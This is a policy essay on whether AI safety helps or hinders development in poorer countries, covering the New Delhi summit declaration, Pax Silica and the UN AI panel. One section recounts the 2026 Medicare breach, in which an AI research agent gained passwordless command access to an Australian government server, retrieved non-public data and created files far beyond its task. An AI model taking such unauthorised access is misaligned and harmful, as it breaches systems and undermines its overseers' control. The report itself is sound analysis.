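Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety helps innovation. They use "Global Majority" for roughly the countries that ORF calls the Global South, and define safety broadly enough to include catastrophic misuse and job disruption as well as bias. They argue that these countries have fewer resources to absorb a shock, so preventing one is worth more to them. A ransomware attack in 2022 targeted more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. The attack shows how costly weak defences can be,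 but not how much AI adds to that cost. Their other figure, for the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021, is unreliable. They give it as both 10% of GDP and $4.12 billion, but Africa's GDP was more than $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be well under 1%.

They also argue that people adopt technology they trust. Their example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users. But M-PESA can also support the opposite conclusion, since Kenya's central bank allowed it to start in 2007, years before the country passed a law on payment systems. This suggests that supervision and a reliable product can matter more than a full set of rules at the start.

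Trust in AI is already high in many developing countries, as Wiaterek and colleagues acknowledge, so a lack of trust may not be what is slowing adoption. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues treat the same trust as a weakness. They cite a survey in which Brazilians' trust in AI far exceeded their understanding of it, and warn that a persuasive system could manipulate such people more easily. On this view, safety work is valuable because it gives people better grounds for their trust, even if it doesn't increase adoption.

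Manipulation is one of six risks they describe, along with economic decline, more damaging wars, more durable authoritarian rule, the subordination of local cultures, and systems that escape human control. The economic risk affects development most directly. Rich countries have moved work such as IT services and telemarketing to places where labour is cheaper. If AI can do that work, companies may bring it home and automate it, and the poorer country loses the jobs and the export income. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour would not prevent this, so safety in the narrow sense protects development from only some threats.

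The case that safety is a burden is strongest for a government with few regulators. An official who spends a month studying frontier models cannot spend that month enforcing the data protection law. Abungu and colleagues concede that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these governments' attention and resources, and that many countries have no data protection law or struggle to implement the one they have. That study may also achieve little, because the developers are abroad and a country with a small market has few ways to make them answer questions.

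Caution can also do harm. In a district without a radiologist, a tool that misreads some X-rays may still be better than having nobody read them, and a rule written for well-staffed European hospitals could keep it out. Strict rules also burden small firms, which is one reason the February 2026 report prefers flexible ones. Richer states could make their rules a condition of access to the technology. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published a warning that countries might accept security-focused rules to get the technology, even if those rules concentrated development in a few places.

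This is a good argument against copying the AI Act, whose high-risk duties the EU itself has needed more time to apply, and against building a national version of the British institute. Few developing countries could match the additional £500 million that Britain's latest budget put into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The argument is less convincing against cheap precautions, or against sharing the expensive work.

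Countries such as India would also give up some influence if they left safety to the countries that build frontier AI. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, argue that such countries could affect catastrophic risks by regulating the data centres on their soil, the people who adapt open models, and the workers whose feedback helps to train AI. They add that developing countries have often shaped international rules by how they framed them, for example by arguing that cutting carbon emissions would hinder growth. They say these countries may come to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development. ORF's development-first writing could encourage that view, although it is mostly about applications and does not call for an unrestricted race to build stronger models.

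### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia is much richer than most of the countries in this debate, but like them it had not built the system involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

The agent, an internal OpenAI system assigned to research medical spending, lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence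 that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

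The incident falls on both sides of Yadav's distinction between safety and security. It was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its agent went far beyond what a research task required, and a security failure for Australia, because an outside system got through a weak point in a government server. Better behaviour by the agent or a better-protected server could have prevented it, but Australia controlled only the server.

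Australia had relied mainly on existing laws and its new AI Safety Institute. In March 2026, *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) criticised a national plan that stressed data centres, infrastructure and training after the government scrapped its proposal for an expert advisory body. The government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An official review also told it to consider requiring misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents to be reported by set deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

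The breach is evidence that frontier AI can reach countries that did not build it, but it did little direct harm, so it is not evidence that catastrophe is likely. It also shows which safety measures a poorer country could afford. Checking a security inbox every few hours costs very little, and repairing weak servers is worthwhile whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Confirming the breach took more resources, including specialists who test systems by trying to break into them, whom a small government might have to borrow from another country. Such a government would find it even harder to force OpenAI to report within days instead of months. Many countries could demand that together at little cost to each, but they would first have to agree on what a company must report and to whom.

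## What New Delhi and the UN talks show about the disagreement

Governments met in New Delhi four months before the Medicare breach and could have agreed on what AI companies must report and to whom. Instead, they endorsed a declaration that puts no duties on companies or governments. Its choice of subjects favours the development side, but it leaves out several things that ORF's development-first authors wanted. The UN talks that opened in Geneva in July put safety and development on one agenda, but they have no binding power either.

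### What governments and companies agreed

The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. Under most of them, governments state a shared aim and then "take note of" or "recognize" a project that countries can choose to join. On access, for example, governments recognise that AI resources should be more affordable and take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. They name no funding, no deadline and no body to review progress. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

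The ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Press reports give lower figures because countries kept joining. India's IT ministry counted 88 endorsers on 21 February. Bangladesh raised the total to 89, the number in the copy on the Indian embassy in Belgrade's website, and Costa Rica and Guatemala brought it to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Colombia is the remaining addition. All these totals include the EU and the UN agency, so a headline about "91 countries" overstates the count by two.

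Far fewer governments endorsed the more specific texts. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, reports that 22 countries endorsed the diffusion charter, 24 endorsed principles for retraining workers, and 20 countries and UNICEF endorsed an alliance for inclusion through AI. Twenty-two countries and UNICEF, but not the United States, endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems.

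The Commons is the most practical of these projects. It is meant to gather benchmarks, methods for auditing a system or reducing its bias, and guides to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A government that wants to buy an AI system for sorting benefit claims could take a fairness test from the collection, adapt it to its own population and run it before paying. India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group meets twice a year. No country has to use the tools or publish its results. The Commons also can't supply the auditors Nandi wanted India to train.

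Thirteen AI companies made separate commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI among them. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the companies agreed to produce anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen testing across languages and cultural settings.

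Both promises could be useful. A labour ministry that knows which tasks call-centre workers already hand to AI can plan retraining before the jobs disappear. But each company decides what to release, and outsiders can't check a total without seeing the records behind it. The promise on languages matters for safety as well as inclusion, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Bengali. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language promise the first of its kind and "clear, albeit nonbinding".

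### How ORF's recommendations fared

Before the summit, Yadav and colleagues wrote that the insights from ORF's 22 events would "contribute towards the Leaders' Declaration". The table compares their seven recommendations with the declaration and the other outputs.

| ORF's recommendation | Closest match in the summit's outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Govern for trust and resilience, with sandboxes instead of fixed checklists | Support for voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks"; adaptable tools in the Trusted AI Commons; no mention of sandboxes in the declaration | Partly taken up |
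| Pass data protection laws that cover consent for AI training | None in the declaration, where the word "data" does not occur; the companies' promise concerns usage statistics, not consent | Absent |
| Invest in skills, including those of teachers and specialists in other fields | A theme on human capital, principles for retraining and a workforce playbook; nothing specific on teachers in the declaration | Taken up |
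| Use India as a testbed and export what works | The Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses across regions; no special role for India | Partly taken up |
| Build AI on open DPI | Support for "robust digital infrastructure" and, where appropriate, open-source applications; no mention of DPI | Partly taken up |
| Plan AI together with energy and water | Principles on energy efficiency and a playbook on resilient infrastructure; no mention of water, renewables or nuclear power in the declaration | Partly taken up |
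| Form coalitions of middle powers and the Global South | General support for international cooperation; no such coalition | Absent |

One recommendation closely matched the outcomes, four matched them partly, and two did not match them at all. The match on skills is weak evidence of influence, because almost every government and company favours training. ORF also chose event themes that fitted the summit's priorities, so some overlap was certain.

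The timing adds to the doubt about ORF's influence. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to member states on 10 February, contains a draft that differs from the final text only in small corrections. That draft was already marked "revised", and ORF had held its last event on 29 January. Officials who attended the earlier events could still have carried ideas into the first drafts, so the timing doesn't rule out influence.

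Better evidence would be an idea distinctive to ORF's meetings that later appeared in the declaration. The best candidates are the two funds attributed to the Cairo meeting and the AI Transparency Forum proposed in Johannesburg, but none of the three appears in it. Bhatia and colleagues credit the languages commitment to years of research and advocacy by others.

After the summit, ORF America published *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, an assessment by Jeffrey D. Bean, who manages its technology policy programme. He judged India to be "riding high in its attempt to shape AI for all", citing Stanford's AI rankings and the number of small language models in development. He added that the summit's goals would require collaboration and joint investment, and urged Washington to keep treating work with India as a priority. The report by Yadav and colleagues has a different emphasis, since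 they wanted coalitions partly to protect countries from limits set by the United States.

### Did wider agreement cost too much?

The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the first two had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science official who spoke for the United States in New Delhi, told the same summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. An administration could hold that view and still endorse the declaration, because the declaration does not set up any form of governance.

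Support was weaker in Africa, where 12 of 54 countries endorsed the declaration. South Africa did not endorse it, though ORF had held three of its events there and named it as a partner for India. Nigeria is also missing from the official list, but CPPR counts it among the supporters of the Trusted AI Commons.

Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) compares New Delhi's signature count with those of the three earlier summits, which it gives as 29, 11 and 60. The 11 counts only the leaders' declaration at Seoul. The separate ministerial statement there had 28 backers, including the EU, so the series could equally be 29, 28 and 60.

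The number of signatories also depends on whom the host invited. Yadav and colleagues count 28 participating states at Bletchley, so every country there signed. More than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, where about 60 countries and organisations signed. Over 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi and most of them signed, a real improvement on Paris. Bletchley's list was shorter because Britain held a smaller meeting, not because its declaration was less acceptable.

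Organiser attributes the wider agreement to a shift in subject from AI's possible harms to its benefits. The wording supports this. Yadav and colleagues listed two of the summit's themes as "Safe and trusted AI" and "Inclusion for social empowerment". In the draft of 10 February, these were "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The words "safe", "risk", "inclusive" and "Global South" do not appear in the final declaration.

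The draft does not show who asked for the new names. American pressure is a plausible explanation, given the US position in Paris. The change from "safe" to "secure" is the one Yadav had warned about 11 months earlier. The final text is a little broader than its heading, because governments also call for "trustworthy and robust" AI, and the Trusted AI Commons includes tools for finding bias. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not join the Commons.

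The declaration also fell short for supporters of development. A government can endorse affordable access without paying for it, and the declaration would not stop a foreign company from training a model on a poor country's data without consent. Competition received little attention. CPPR reports that Mozilla was one of the few organisations to hold a session on it, and warns that market concentration may limit the benefits of AI more than the cost of following rules does.

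The declaration still has defenders. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) concedes that getting so many parties to agree made the text broad and generic, but considers it more significant than most such statements because AI models had just become much better at office work. Stuart Russell, who had attended ORF's closed-door dialogue the previous autumn, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

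Others objected to the event as a whole. The Brookings commentary calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". By CPPR's figures, companies announced $250 billion of investment, including $110 billion from Reliance, ORF's largest donor. Heads of state and executives had their own high-level sessions, but civil society and labour groups did not. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports complaints of corporate capture and of organisers physically excluding civil society. In GIGA's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Sangeeta Mahapatra found that officials and technology leaders did not address rising electricity demand or possible job losses in their debates, though the declaration refers to both indirectly.

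Judging by the text, India did give up content to get wider agreement. The loss was more in subject matter than in legal force, because the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations were not binding either. But at Bletchley, governments had at least named the dangers that worried them, which gave critics something to hold them to.

### Pax Silica and the middle powers

During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals and energy to chips, data centres and networks. EnterpriseAM's *India enters US-led Pax Silica technology alliance* counts India as the 11th country to join the United States in the group, after countries including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Commentators in India had worried that it would be left out, and in January the American ambassador was still promising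 an invitation, as Mohanty recounts.

Countries have practical reasons to join Pax Silica. A data centre needs advanced chips, which need processed minerals, so a shortage at any stage can delay the whole project. Yadav and colleagues also worried about China's control of critical minerals, which Pax Silica could weaken if its members develop other sources. The group is unlikely to ease their other worry, American control of advanced computing, because Washington leads it. According to Brookings, the US government also promoted a programme at the summit that would help partners build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models. A country in the programme could keep its sensitive data at home and still depend on American suppliers for upgrades.

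Pax Silica also divides the coalition recommended at ORF's events. Of the five middle powers that Yadav and colleagues name, India, Australia and Japan belong to it, while Brazil and South Africa were not members when India joined. India can belong to Pax Silica and still form the coalition, but if Washington asked members to restrict sales of a component to outsiders, India might have to choose between its supplier and its proposed partners. That is hypothetical so far. Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026) described the group's plans as "heavy on announcements and light on executable policy".

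India has since leaned the same way. It stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, notes that many members of the BRICS group of emerging economies joined, and warns that India risks isolation just as it prepares to host a BRICS summit.

The idea of a middle-power coalition has nonetheless gained support outside ORF. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them. Gideon Rachman is more doubtful in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), arguing that smaller nations are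 already "dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

Rachman's objection is strongest against the hope that middle powers can become fully independent. They could still buy chips together, share the cost of testing models or agree on one set of reporting rules for companies that want to sell to them. These steps rely on their buying power and don't require a frontier model. The poorest countries would find it harder to influence such arrangements, since they have little buying power and might be excluded from the members' decisions.

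### The UN panel and the first Global Dialogue

Every state has a seat at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed on the terms for two new bodies, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings. Companies, academics and civil society groups can also attend if they register.

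The two bodies are meant to inform decisions rather than make them. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres hoped the panel would help countries "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination". If governments agree on how often a safeguard fails, they can argue about what to do instead of whether there is a problem. The Dialogue complements other forums without replacing them, and its mandate excludes military AI.

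The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with the panel's preliminary report. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Governments then discussed the opportunities of AI, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also covers the concentration of power in a few technology companies and the growing differences between regional approaches to governance.

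This agenda suits both positions in ORF's work better than the New Delhi Declaration did. The panel's warning supports Yadav's and Shrivastava's worry that safety is falling behind, but it doesn't establish that competition between states is the cause, since safeguards could lag simply because the technical problems are hard. The sessions on access dealt with the shortages of computing power and skills that concern Yadav and colleagues.

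The two aims can still clash. At the General Assembly in September, Pakistan backed calls to pace frontier AI development but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Limiting the most powerful models might reduce danger everywhere but also preserve the lead of countries that already have them. Pakistan's position implies that richer states would have to offer access to existing AI to win support for such limits.

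Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further that week and called for a UN convention on AI. Neither Türkiye nor Pakistan is on the official list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so the UN gave a platform to governments missing from that list. But a convention would bind only the states that ratified it, and the United States is unlikely to do so for now because it rejects global governance.

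A seat also doesn't guarantee influence. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) lists the G20, the G7, BRICS, UN agencies and think tanks among the conveners of meetings on AI governance in recent years. A large foreign ministry can send specialists to all these meetings, while a small one may have to send a diplomat who also covers trade and climate and relies on other countries' drafts.

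ORF has engaged with the UN mainly through events. On 24 September 2025, during the General Assembly, it held two in New York with the UN's India office and the Reliance Foundation. Ministers and senior UN officials discussed aid, trade and technology as ways to meet the UN's development goals, with India's DPI as a model for other countries. In Geneva on 14 January 2026, at an event with Carnegie India and India's mission to the UN, speakers outlined a "third way" between deregulation and centralised control. This approach fits the Dialogue's loose design quite well. Yet none of the seven recommendations that Yadav and colleagues published the next month gives the UN a role in governing AI. Yadav and colleagues favour coalitions, which can act without waiting for every government but leave most governments out.

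### The meetings planned for 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The UN's second Dialogue will take place in New York that May, according to the United Nations (2026). The Swiss organisers can draw on the work of the panel, which had not yet reported when New Delhi hosted its summit. Alanoca and Okolo describe calls for a change of course in Geneva after the treatment of civil society in New Delhi.

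A summit can also check whether companies kept the promises they made at the previous one. The Swiss could ask each of the 13 companies what usage data it has published since February 2026 and which languages it has tested its models in, then publish the answers side by side. This would need no treaty, and the United States could hardly call it global governance, since the companies made the promises themselves.
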